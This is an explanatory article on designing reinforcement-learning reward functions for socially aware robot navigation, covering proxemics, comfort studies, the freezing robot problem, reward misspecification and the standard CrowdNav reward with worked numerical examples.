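# Designing reward functions for socially aware robot navigation: simple real-world signals and complex simulated rewards

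## What a reward function is and how simulated and real-world ones differ

Socially aware navigation means getting a robot to its destination among people while respecting their safety, comfort and customs. Many of these robots learn by reinforcement. They try movements, receive a number after each one, and over many attempts come to favour the movements that lead to higher totals. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers, and the robot's builders must write this rule or find another source for the numbers.

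A delivery robot is moving down a hospital corridor as a nurse walks towards it, and there is just enough room for them to pass each other. The robot can keep going straight and leave the nurse to step aside, slow down and pass within touching distance while keeping close to one wall, stop well short and let the nurse go by, or turn round and try another corridor. It can avoid a collision with any of these choices, but most people would call at least one of them rude.

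### The corridor as a learning problem

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next, including where the robot and the nurse are, how fast each is moving, and where the walls and the goal are. An *action* is a choice of movement, such as a speed and a turning rate that the robot holds for a quarter of a second. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, since the nurse may step left, step right or stop to check a phone. The *reward* is a single number that the robot receives after every action. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward for each step it is delayed.

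*Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning* (2025), a paper on training robots to move through crowds, divides the state of the robot and pedestrians into observable and unobservable parts. For example, a laser scanner can detect a nurse's position, but no sensor on the robot can measure which door the nurse is heading for.

What the robot learns is a *policy*, the rule that picks its next action. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, define it as the probability of taking each action in each state. A good policy is one that earns a high *return*, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on:

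$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the next action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. It uses the expected return because the nurse's movements are partly random.

The discount factor in this formula can change which behaviour the robot learns, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the end of the corridor and a penalty of 0.04 for every quarter-second step that the robot spends within half a metre of the nurse. Squeezing past takes 20 steps, and the robot is too close on steps 8, 9 and 10. Waiting takes 28 steps and incurs no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, squeezing past has a return of about 0.083 and waiting about 0.058, so the trained robot squeezes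 past. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about 0.715 and 0.762, so it waits. The penalty is the same in both cases, but at 0.9 the reward for arriving shrinks so fast with delay that eight extra steps reduce the return more than three steps too close to the nurse.

Akalin and Loutfi report that discount factors between 0.7 and 0.95 are common when the robot and person take turns, and that 0.99 or more seems to suit long runs in which the robot decides at every sensor frame. Steering down a corridor is an example of the second case.

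### More than avoiding collisions

A reward function that only rewarded arrival and penalised crashes would favour the quickest route that hits nobody. In the corridor, that means driving straight at the nurse and relying on the nurse to move. Socially aware navigation also requires the robot to follow social norms. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) gives examples such as keeping an appropriate distance, not cutting between people in conversation, anticipating where people will walk, and responding to gestures. It also adopts eight principles from earlier work, including legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness and proactivity.

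Comfort is separate from physical safety in this literature. A robot can pass the nurse safely and still be unpleasant to meet. The 2024 review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* calls comfort "perceived safety" and ties it to the robot's distance from people, how natural its movements look and whether it startles anyone.

Distance is the easiest of these norms to put into numbers, and most of the numbers trace back to *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), by the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall. Hall sorted the distances people keep from one another into four zones, each with a near and a far phase. The study of these distances is called proxemics. The table converts Hall's feet and inches to rounded metres.

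| Zone | Near phase | Far phase | What Hall associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | contact to 0.15 m | 0.15 to 0.45 m | comforting, wrestling, whispering |
| Personal | 0.45 to 0.75 m | 0.75 to 1.2 m | close companions; at the far end, "arm's length" |
| Social | 1.2 to 2.1 m | 2.1 to 3.6 m | colleagues and casual gatherings; further out, formal business |
| Public | 3.6 to 7.6 m | over 7.6 m | public speaking, important figures |

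The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked from different distances, and they measured the gap whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. They found eight distances this way, which Hall later cut to four after watching people in social situations. Hall based the descriptions of these distances on observing and interviewing healthy middle-class adults, mostly natives of the northeastern United States, and warned that these descriptions did not represent Americans in general, let alone all people. Hall added that noise or dim light draws people closer together.

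Copying these zones into a reward causes problems in the corridor, because people walking past each other come closer than the social zone allows. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which pedestrians keep about 0.75 m apart at the closest point of passing, well inside Hall's personal zone. A reward that penalized every entry into that zone would therefore penalize ordinary walking.

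The shape of personal space is also uncertain. Hall's zones are circles, and *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (2026) cites several robotics studies that adopted them, as well as evidence for egg-shaped, elliptical and asymmetric zones. People need more room in front of them when they walk. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022) refers to a finding that walkers use a space reaching about 4.5 m ahead.

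People also treat robots differently from other pedestrians. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues compared encounters in four sets of recordings from Europe, North America and Asia. In the recordings with a faster-moving robot, people gave the robot about 0.23 m more clearance than they gave each other when the space was less crowded, but only about 0.05 m more when the space was busier. The right distance therefore depends on the robot's speed and on how crowded the space is, and a single fixed threshold accounts for neither.

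### One number on the robot, several in the simulator

Akalin and Loutfi noticed a pattern in how researchers handle rewards of this kind. They were working through a list of nine obstacles that Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, had drawn up to explain why a method so successful in simulated worlds had spread so slowly to real ones:

1. training from fixed logs that some other controller produced;
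2. learning on the real system from few samples;
3. states and actions with many continuous dimensions;
4. safety constraints that the system should never, or almost never, violate;
5. tasks in which part of the state is hidden, or seems to change at random;
6. reward functions that are unspecified, multi-objective or risk-sensitive;
7. operators who want explanations of what the policy does;
8. decisions in real time, at the control frequency of the machine;
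9. delays, sometimes of unknown length, in sensors, actuators or rewards.

In their sixth item, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the owners of a system often don't know clearly what they want to optimise. They train it on one measure and then discover others they also need to maintain. Most real rewards balance sub-goals, such as speed and energy use. Averages can also mislead. A factory policy has to work on every robot, and by the same logic, a good average over a hundred nurses can hide the one the robot frightened. The follow-up paper *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) narrows the item to multi-objective rewards and reports that much of the work of deployment goes into trading off objectives.

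Some of the papers in Akalin and Loutfi's survey train a robot in simulation and then test it with people, using a different reward function in each setting. Akalin and Loutfi write that the real-world reward is generally "simplified to one parameter", such as the user's feedback or preset numbers, while the simulated reward includes several.

Two studies elsewhere in the survey illustrate this switch. Yang and colleagues trained a companion robot for older people in a simulator. When they moved to a physical Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, the user supplied the reward by touching its head for approval or its left hand for disapproval. Churamani and colleagues taught a robot called Nico to show emotions on its face. During pre-training, the reward was the symmetry of the eyebrows and mouth. Afterwards, it was a participant's judgment of whether the expression suited the conversation. Symmetry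 is not a complex reward, so the Nico study fits the pattern only loosely. The source of its reward changed from a geometric rule to a person's opinion.

A physical robot can also learn from more than one signal. In two other studies that Akalin and Loutfi describe, a Tega robot tutoring children learned from a weighted sum of two measures. Gordon and colleagues combined how positive the child's face looked with how engaged the child seemed. Park and colleagues combined engagement with learning gains, and trained a separate policy for each child over six to eight sessions.

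### Why the two kinds of reward come apart

The list of nine obstacles and Akalin and Loutfi's survey largely explain the pattern, though that passage of the survey does not.

Extra reward terms are easy to add in a simulator. The program already holds the exact position and speed of every simulated pedestrian, so a term for distance takes about one line of code, as does a term for jerky turning. For example, *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) adds up a base term, a progress term and a rotation term, with a penalty when the gap between the robot's edge and a person falls below 0.2 m. A simulator can also score comfort at every step using a formula the designer chooses, though that formula may be wrong.

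A simulated robot can also repeat an encounter as often as the designer likes and faster than real time, whereas long sessions with a physical robot tire the users and wear out the hardware, as Akalin and Loutfi note. In the corridor example, a million steps of a quarter of a second each would take a physical robot about 69 hours of continuous driving toward nurses. Learning also requires the robot to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that this exploration has consequences on a real system, and here they affect the person standing in front of the robot.

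Measurements are also less accurate in the real world. Suppose the robot's estimate of the nurse's position is off by 10 cm, an invented but ordinary figure. If the penalty threshold is 0.2 m, the robot can be penalized for passing at 0.25 m or avoid a penalty when passing at 0.15 m. Each additional reward term that depends on a measured position adds its own errors, and the designer has few trials to average them out.

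Comfort is the hardest to measure because no sensor reads it. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that recommender systems can't observe a user's mental state, and neither can a robot in a corridor. The robot can get a judgement from the nurse, through a button or a spoken answer, or guess at one from how the nurse reacts. Either way the signal is coarse, since a person walking down a corridor won't give separate scores for distance, speed, passing side and surprise four times a second.

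A simple signal from a person can reflect several things at once. When a nurse says "no" to a robot, the answer may reflect the robot's distance, its speed, the hum of its motor and the nurse's mood, and the robot has no way to tell which of them mattered. A simulated reward has separate terms that the designer can inspect, but all of them are the designer's own guesses about people, and the reward values are computed without human feedback.

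### How far the observation reaches

Akalin and Loutfi discuss this pattern in three sentences. There they write "some papers" and "generally" without naming or counting the papers, so it is unclear how many studies they had in mind.

Their survey also covers much more than navigation. It includes physical robots that interact with people in almost any way, such as tutors, bartenders, joke-tellers and a robot that learned to shake hands, but excludes work done entirely in simulation. Navigation is a side issue. The survey does describe an experiment by Patompak and colleagues in which people told a robot aloud whether they approved of its distance, so Kabir and Mysorewala are a little harsh in saying that it does not discuss socially aware navigation. The survey also dates from February 2021, so it misses much later work. Kabir and Mysorewala compare more than 100 navigation studies based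 on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and their search runs to 2025.

For navigation, then, the pattern is a hypothesis to test. One reason to expect a poor fit is that a policy needs a reward only while it is learning. A team that trains its robot in simulation, freezes the policy and deploys it in a real corridor has no real-world reward function. The comparison applies only where the robot keeps learning among people, or where somebody scores its physical runs with a reward.

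## Why good behaviour around people is hard to write as a reward

The designer has to decide what the reward should capture before writing any formula. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) sets out the eight principles that Kabir and Mysorewala adopt.

The table sorts the principles by how well a robot can measure them and gives a proxy for each, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

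| Principle | What it asks of the robot | Can the robot measure it? | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | harm no person, robot or surroundings | mostly | number of collisions; shortest time to collision |
| Social competency | follow local conventions | partly, once someone writes the convention down | passing on the customary side |
| Understanding other agents | predict and accommodate what others do | partly | error in predicted paths |
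| Proactivity | take the initiative to prevent or end a standoff | partly | time spent stalled; total time for everyone to reach their goals |
| Politeness | be considerate in movement and signals | partly | crossing close in front of someone |
| Comfort | cause no annoyance or stress | no | distance to the nearest person; jerky motion |
| Legibility | let people work out where it is going | no | whether people can see the robot |
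| Contextual appropriateness | suit the place, the task and the people | no | none; it sets the weights of the other seven |

Most of these proxies come from metrics that Francis and colleagues recommend or discuss, but they don't assign every metric to a principle, and the entries for politeness, social competency and understanding other agents are only obvious candidates. For the social principles, they consider reports from people who met the robot the best measure, and computed metrics a cheaper, repeatable substitute. They looked for a convincing way to show that one metric is better than another but found none.

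A reward has an extra problem because it is usually given at every step. Francis and colleagues warn that a per-step score suits reinforcement learning only if its sum reflects how the whole task went, which it generally doesn't. For example, if a robot followed a nurse down an entire corridor at a distance of 1.3 m, a penalty for coming within 1.2 m would never apply, even though few nurses would like being followed that closely the whole way.

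### Comfort is hidden

No sensor measures comfort, and *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* notes that there are no universal rules for defining it. Researchers therefore send robots past volunteers and ask the volunteers how it felt.

In the first of two experiments in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, 32 people walked down a corridor while a Pepper robot drove past at 0.35 m/s. The passing distance, measured between centres, ranged from 50 to 130 cm. Average comfort on a seven-point scale rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm, and beyond 90 cm an extra 10 cm made no reliable difference. A simple curve fitted the ratings well:

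$$C(d) = 1 + a_0\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the passing distance, $a_0$ sets the maximum comfort, and $\sigma$ sets how much distance is needed to reach it. A designer could use this curve directly in a reward.

However, comfort in the same experiment also varied with the order of the distances, which the curve leaves out. Over the same set of distances, comfort averaged 6.19 when the robot passed further away on each trial and 5.64 when it passed closer on each trial. The researchers suspect that people were comparing each pass with the one before. A reward based on distance alone would give both sequences the same total.

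### Distance is only part of it

The second experiment used an industrial robot, four speeds and 22 new volunteers, one of whom was excluded from the analysis. People were less comfortable when the robot moved faster. They also rated being overtaken at 4.55 and being passed head-on at 5.51, although the overtaking trials used only the two higher speeds, which may explain some of the difference. Adding speed to the formula gave poor results, so the researchers fitted a separate curve to each combination of speed and direction.

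Time to collision combines distance and speed in one number. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, use a version that divides the distance between robot and person by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

$$t = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A robot 1 m from a nurse will reach the nurse in 2 seconds if it is closing at 0.5 m/s, but in 0.4 seconds at 2.5 m/s.

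In a study by Jafari and colleagues, 32 volunteers each met a robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide, at either 1.4 m/s or a jogging pace of 2.8 m/s. A hidden operator steered the robot, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself. The researchers compared six measurements with the comfort ratings, using a correlation that runs from 0 for no relationship to 1. The correlation was 0.269 for the shortest time to collision, 0.219 for minimum distance and 0.214 for robot speed. Sideways distance when passing and how sharply the robot turned had no statistically significant relationship with comfort.

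These relationships are weak, and rules based on them predict comfort poorly. Jafari and colleagues' minimum-distance rule classes a pass as comfortable if the robot stays at least 1 m away. It was right for 82 of the 145 passes with complete data, or 57%. Of the 83 passes closer than 1 m, people rated 48 as comfortable. A score combining all six measurements was right for 96 passes, but calling every pass comfortable would have been right for 95. The combined score still carries some information, since people were comfortable in 78% of the passes it classed as comfortable and 49% of the others. That difference is probably overstated, because the researchers tested the score on the data they had used to build it.

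People's comfort also depends on when the robot moves aside. In a small pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a delivery robot that a person was secretly controlling in a corridor. They liked it best when it started in the middle and moved to one side. When it moved aside only 2 or 4 m away, the abrupt swerve made them feel less safe. Six metres still felt uncomfortably close, and some people found 10 m confusing, so the team settled on 8 m. A reward based only on the closest passing distance would give an early move and a late one the same score if the robot passed at the same distance.

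A robot that moves unpredictably may bother people more than one that moves close to them. In *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues had 21 people slide a stylus across a table while a robot arm moved back and forth beside them, and analysed data from 18. In the regular pattern, the arm always came right up to the usual path of the person's hand. In the most erratic pattern, it stopped 26 mm short on average, yet people swerved about 60 mm away from it, compared with 41 mm for the regular arm. A model based on nearness predicts the reverse. But the participants' anxiety ratings did not differ significantly between patterns, so the swerve may reflect caution as much as discomfort. People seated beside an arm may also react differently from people walking past a mobile robot.

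Smoothness may also matter to pedestrians. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) compared two automatic controllers with two conditions in which a person drove the robot. Both controllers used the social force model, which treats people and walls as if they pushed the robot away. Pedestrians found the controller that accounted for time to collision more comfortable than the standard one, but they preferred the human-driven robot to either. Their other ratings suggest they preferred it because it moved more smoothly.

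The studies don't agree on every factor. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), comfort depended on how much the robot's workspace overlapped with the person's, but not on the robot's speed or legibility. That robot moved slowly, so the result is weak evidence about a robot coming down a corridor at walking pace.

### Norms vary and conflict

A designer could measure all these factors and still not have a single reward that works in every building. Francis and colleagues point out that a robot may need to drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with the same floor plan. A warehouse robot may need to move at a speed that would unnerve diners in a restaurant. People also differ in how many errors they tolerate. Participants at the symposium behind the paper reported that newcomers tolerated fewer than robotics researchers, who tolerated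 fewer than the staff who looked after the robots every day.

Sometimes two principles call for opposite actions in the same place. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital "crash cart" robot taking an emergency drug to a doctor, which should give politeness less weight than a robot delivering mail along the same corridor. Politeness can also conflict with proactivity. If a robot and a nurse reach a doorway together and each politely waits for the other, neither gets through until one goes first or waves the other on.

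Comfort and speed also conflict. Jafari and colleagues compared automatic controllers with human drivers, and the more comfortable of the two automatic controllers was the slower one. Their measurements can't establish how much delay a given gain in comfort is worth, so the designer has to decide that for each job.

### People react to the robot

A reward is even harder to write because people change their behaviour in response to the robot. The robots in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* drove along a fixed path and never tried to avoid anyone. In the second experiment, people added about 12 cm to a planned distance of 60 cm, and less than 8 cm to wider distances. Overtaking trials in which the robot never drew level with the person inflate these averages, but the pattern also appeared when the robot passed people head-on. A reward based on the actual distance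 would therefore credit the robot for room that the person made.

A low collision count can hide danger. Francis and colleagues recount several cases in which robots with a good safety record around their developers later hit visitors. The developers had probably learned, without noticing, to keep out of the way, so the low count partly reflected their own behaviour.

Excessive caution also shifts work onto people. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) compares several planners in a head-on meeting between a robot and a person. One very cautious planner causes no collision, but it stops almost at once and leaves the person to do most of the avoiding. Another also causes no collision, but it moves aside so unclearly that the person sways back and forth before choosing a side.

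### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes an extreme form of this caution. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes a needless detour, even though a usable path typically exists.

The problem starts with predicting how people will move. A typical planner estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds and keeps the robot out of those areas. The estimates become less certain further into the future, so the areas grow. In a crowd, they merge until they cover the whole floor.

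Better predictions seem like the obvious cure, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that even perfect ones would not be enough. Suppose the planner knows exactly where all $n$ people will walk. The cost of a robot path $f^{R}$ is then

$$J(f^{R}) = c(f^{R}, \bar z^{1}, \bar z^{2}, \dots, \bar z^{n})$$

where $\bar z^{i}$ is the known path of person $i$ and $c$ adds up the length of the robot's path and its penalties for collisions. The planner can change only $f^{R}$. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill the floor and the cost of even the best robot path keeps rising. Uncertainty makes this worse, but removing it doesn't solve the problem.

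The mistake is to treat people's paths as fixed. If three nurses walk side by side down a corridor, a planner that does this treats them as a moving wall, although they would probably open a gap, as people do for one another. Trautman therefore predicts the movements of the robot and the people together, so that the plan allows for each to give way a little. Assuming that people will always yield would also get the robot moving, but Trautman rejects this because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

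Trautman tested these ideas over 488 runs in a busy Caltech dining hall. The best cooperative planner performed about as well as people driving the robot at densities approaching one person per square metre. A planner that predicted people's movements without expecting them to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

*L2B* (2020), a paper on learning to balance safety and efficiency in crowds, reports that earlier policies trained with reinforcement learning could also freeze or take long detours in congested spaces. A strong penalty for being near people makes this more likely, as a small extension of the corridor example shows.

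Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 and each step too close to someone costs $\lambda$. The robot has to pass $n$ people and spends three steps too close to each. Ignoring discounting, the return for going ahead is

$$1 - 3n\lambda$$

and the return for standing still is 0. With a penalty of 0.04, going ahead is worthwhile with up to eight people but not with nine. Doubling the penalty to 0.08 makes the robot stop at five. A designer who raises the penalty to make the robot more considerate may therefore get one that blocks the corridor. Widening the distance at which the penalty starts has a similar effect, because the robot then spends more steps too close to each person.

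These numbers are for a case where nobody makes room and waiting carries no penalty. If the training includes people who step aside, the robot loses less reward by going ahead. A small penalty for each time step of delay also discourages freezing, but too large a penalty makes the robot pushy.

### Three ways to get the reward wrong

Misspecification is the gap between the reward someone wrote and the behaviour they wanted. A robot can score well on a misspecified reward and still behave badly. It helps to separate three causes of misspecification in navigation, because each needs a different fix.

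An *omitted aim* is something the designer wanted but left out of the reward. Suppose the reward covers arrival, collisions and distance but not legibility, or how easily people can tell where the robot is going. The robot may hesitate between left and right while staying a metre away from a nurse, and lose no reward. The nurse can end up swaying from side to side, unsure which way to go. Changing the existing weights won't reliably fix this because no term measures legibility, so the designer has to add one.

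With a *poor proxy*, the reward includes the right aim but doesn't measure it closely enough. Distance is the standard example. In the hallway study by Jafari and colleagues, a rule that penalised every pass closer than 1 m would have penalised 48 passes that people found comfortable and failed to penalise 15 that they did not. A larger penalty would only reinforce these mistakes, so the designer needs a better measurement.

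With a *wrong weight*, the reward has suitable aims and measurements but trades the aims off badly. For example, a robotic crash cart that uses a mail robot's weights will wait for people to pass even when a patient needs the drug it carries. The designer can correct this by changing the weights, without adding or replacing any terms.

The cause of a failure may not be clear from the robot's behaviour alone. If a robot stops dead in front of a nurse, its penalty for nearness may be too large (a wrong weight), its distance threshold may treat ordinary passing as an intrusion (a poor proxy), or its reward may not account for blocking people's way (an omitted aim). The reward may even be fine. In Trautman's analysis, the planner fails because its model of how people respond is wrong, and no change to the penalties would correct that model.

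### When a simple proxy may be enough

A simple reward may be enough for some robots. A hospital robot, for example, may always drive at the same speed, in the same corridors, past staff who see it every day. In that case, much of what makes distance a poor proxy elsewhere stays constant. The comfort curve in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* fitted well within each combination of speed and direction, and *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* points to public code that implements it as a continuous function.

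Simple methods can also work when there is enough space. In the dining hall, Trautman found that a basic planner, which reacted to people without modelling their cooperation, was adequate up to 0.55 people per square metre. Many corridors are less crowded than that. In the hallway study, a score built from six measurements did only slightly better than assuming everyone was comfortable.

This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. The comfort studies scored passes that an experimenter set up or an operator drove. Training a robot on a proxy favours whatever movements score highest, including ones no human driver would choose. A distance rule that works for smooth, human-driven passes could fail if a robot learns to keep its distance by swerving at the last moment.

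A direct test would train one robot on a simple reward and another on a richer one, then have people rate encounters with both without knowing which was which. The simple reward would be good enough if the ratings differed by less than a margin fixed in advance, and if this held for new people, speeds and corridors. The researchers should report the worst encounters as well as the average. As a useful first step, Francis and colleagues suggest collecting a large set of encounters with both computed metrics and human ratings, and checking how closely the two agree.

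A designer needs to know whether distance from people is still a good enough guide to good behaviour when speed, crowding and the people themselves change together. Most existing experiments are too narrow to answer this. Of the 39 studies reviewed in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, 30 took place in controlled laboratories and 23 tested only one factor at a time. Such studies can show that distance matters, but only when everything else stays the same.

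## Writing a reward for training in simulation

Many robots that learn to cross a simulated crowd train on the same short reward, which has four cases:

$$R=\begin{cases}-0.25 & \text{if } d<0 \text{ (a collision)}\\ 0.125\,(d-0.2) & \text{if } 0\le d<0.2\\ 1 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest gap, in metres, between the robot's edge and any person's edge during the step. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for hitting someone. It also receives a small penalty when it is within 0.2 m of a person, and this penalty grows as the gap shrinks.

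### Where the standard reward came from

The reward goes back to CADRL, a collision-avoidance method for robots that can't communicate. In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) wanted each robot to reach its goal in the shortest expected time without touching the others. They hardly considered comfort, and described the gap as "too much slack" when a partly trained robot stayed more than 0.4 m from its neighbour.

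They also printed the nearness penalty as $-0.1-d/2$, which is almost certainly a mistake because the penalty would grow as the robot moved away. A different team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), followed the same formulation in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* but printed $-0.1+d/2$. Their simulator, CrowdNav, made the reward popular. Its simulated people cross a 4 m-radius circle using ORCA, a rule by which each person picks a collision-free velocity and expects the others to do their share to avoid collisions.

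A gap of 0.2 m lies inside Hall's intimate zone. This comparison slightly overstates the closeness, because simulators often represent robots and people as discs with a radius of 0.3 m, so a 0.2 m gap puts their centres 0.8 m apart. That is close to the 0.9 m at which comfort levelled off in the corridor experiment with the Pepper robot. Even so, the reward treats every gap above 0.2 m as equally good. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still penalises the robot only below 0.2 m, but its evaluation counts any approach within 0.5 m as discomfort. A robot that passes everyone at 0.3 m would therefore not be penalised for it in training, although the evaluation would count every pass as discomfort.

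### Eight seconds or ten

An invented example shows what these numbers teach a robot. A nurse is standing in its way. The robot can squeeze past and reach its goal in 8 seconds, or 32 quarter-second steps, with four steps about halfway through at a gap of 0.1 m. Or it can make a wide detour that comes near nobody and takes 10 seconds, or 40 steps. The discount factor is 0.99 per step, and a reward on step $k$ counts for $0.99^k$ of its value. (This discounts the first step too, which lowers both returns by the same 1%.)

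Each step at 0.1 m costs $0.125\times 0.1=0.0125$, so the returns are

$$G_{\text{close}}=0.99^{32}-0.0125\,(0.99^{15}+0.99^{16}+0.99^{17}+0.99^{18})\approx 0.725-0.042=0.683$$

$$G_{\text{wide}}=0.99^{40}\approx 0.669$$

The close pass scores higher, so a well-trained robot crowds the nurse. With these weights, one second at 10 cm from someone lowers the reward as much as about 1.5 seconds of extra travel time, so a detour is worth taking only if it adds less than that.

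Doubling the nearness penalty cuts the return for the close pass to about 0.640, so the robot goes around instead. Raising the penalty by about a third would be enough to cause this change. Small differences between versions of the reward therefore matter, and at least two versions are in use. The formula in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* equals $0.5\,(d-0.2)$, four times the undoubled penalty above. The smaller penalty is the larger one multiplied by the 0.25-second time step, as if the designer had set the penalty per second. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation*, use the smaller version, including on a physical robot.

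The discount factor also differs. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* uses 0.9 for each metre the robot would travel at its preferred speed. At 1 m/s, this is about 0.974 per quarter-second step. The table repeats the example with both discount factors.

| Penalty per step at 0.1 m | Discount per step | Close pass | Detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.99 | 0.683 | 0.669 | close pass |
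| 0.025 | 0.99 | 0.640 | 0.669 | detour |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.556 | 0.669 | detour |
| 0.0125 | 0.974 | 0.398 | 0.349 | close pass |
| 0.025 | 0.974 | 0.366 | 0.349 | close pass |
| 0.05 | 0.974 | 0.301 | 0.349 | detour |

With the steeper discount, doubling the smaller penalty no longer changes the robot's choice. Two teams that both report using the standard reward can train robots that behave in opposite ways around people.

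### Terms that designers have added

Each addition to the standard reward answers a particular fault. In the table, $c$ and $w$ are weights that the designer chooses.

| Term | Typical form | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | $w\,(d^{\text{goal}}_{t-1}-d^{\text{goal}}_{t})$ | an untrained robot reaches the goal too rarely to learn from it |
| Time | $-c$ on every step | dawdling |
| Smoothness | $-c\,\lvert\omega\rvert$, where $\omega$ is the turning rate | weaving and jerky turns |
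| Direction | a penalty zone that reaches further on one side of a person | a circle treats front and back alike |
| Groups | the sum of the penalties around everyone nearby | a penalty for the nearest person alone allows cutting between two people talking |
| Flow | $-c\,\max(0,\,-\mathbf{v}_{\text{robot}}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{people}})$ | pushing against a moving crowd |

The flow formula is only an illustration. It applies when the robot's velocity points against the average velocity of the people around it. A penalty on closing speed has a similar effect.

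Distance terms are much more common than the others. *Relative Velocity-Based Reward Model for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Maddumage, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2025) reports that most designs penalise closeness alone and very few use velocity. It is harder to tell which additions work, because success rates from different papers can't be ranked against each other. Kabir and Mysorewala found no standard social metrics and no uniform way of testing across the studies they compared.

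Rewards for progress can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives 10 for arriving and 4 for every metre of progress, so a robot that starts 8 m away can collect about 32 on the way. *Hyp2Nav* (2024) penalises the robot on every step by 0.2 times its remaining distance. If that distance is in metres, a robot 5 m from its goal loses 1 per step, four times the collision penalty. The designer then has to make sure the robot doesn't learn to end the run early by crashing to avoid further penalties.

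Rewarding straight-line progress also misleads a robot that has to go round a wall. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) instead rewards the robot for reaching checkpoints along a planned route. Runs that end in a collision or a timeout still receive some reward for progress, so the robot can learn from failures. The design also sets a separate discomfort distance and penalty for each type of obstacle.

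Time penalties don't transfer well between rewards. H2INT subtracts 0.025 per step, which is tiny beside a goal reward of 10. In the standard reward, where reaching the goal earns 1, the same penalty would lower the return from the two-second detour by about 0.139, on top of the 0.056 lost to discounting. The robot would then crowd the nurse even if the nearness penalty were doubled.

The smoothness term in the table comes from *DenseCAvoid* (2020), which sets $c$ to 0.1 to stop robots oscillating. The term penalizes how fast the robot turns, so a steady turn and a twitch at the same rate receive the same penalty, although the stated aim was to prevent sudden changes.

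### A softer nearness penalty

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Transformable Gaussian Reward Function for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out to reduce the number of settings a designer has to tune. They build reward terms from a bell curve scaled to a chosen height:

$$T(x)=w\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight $w$ sets the height of the curve, $\mu$ sets the position of its peak and $\sigma$ sets its width. A very large $\sigma$ makes the curve almost flat. For the nearness penalty, $x$ is the distance to the closest person, $\mu$ is 0, $w$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.2. The penalty falls from about 0.22 at 0.1 m to 0.01 at 0.5 m, and is zero beyond that.

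Kim and colleagues tested the reward in a 12 m square with 20 simulated people who ignored the robot. With the strongest of five navigation methods, the average success rate rose from 77.1% to 94.1%. The robot also took longer to reach its goal, 17.63 seconds instead of 14.18.

The gain depended heavily on how the simulated pedestrians moved. They followed ORCA in that test, but when they followed the social force model, success rose only from 91.6% to 92.9%. The old reward was also probably badly tuned for this test, which makes it a doubtful baseline. A robot that received people's true future paths succeeded in 5.5% of runs with the old reward and 84.9% with the new one, and knowing those paths should not make a robot fail so often.

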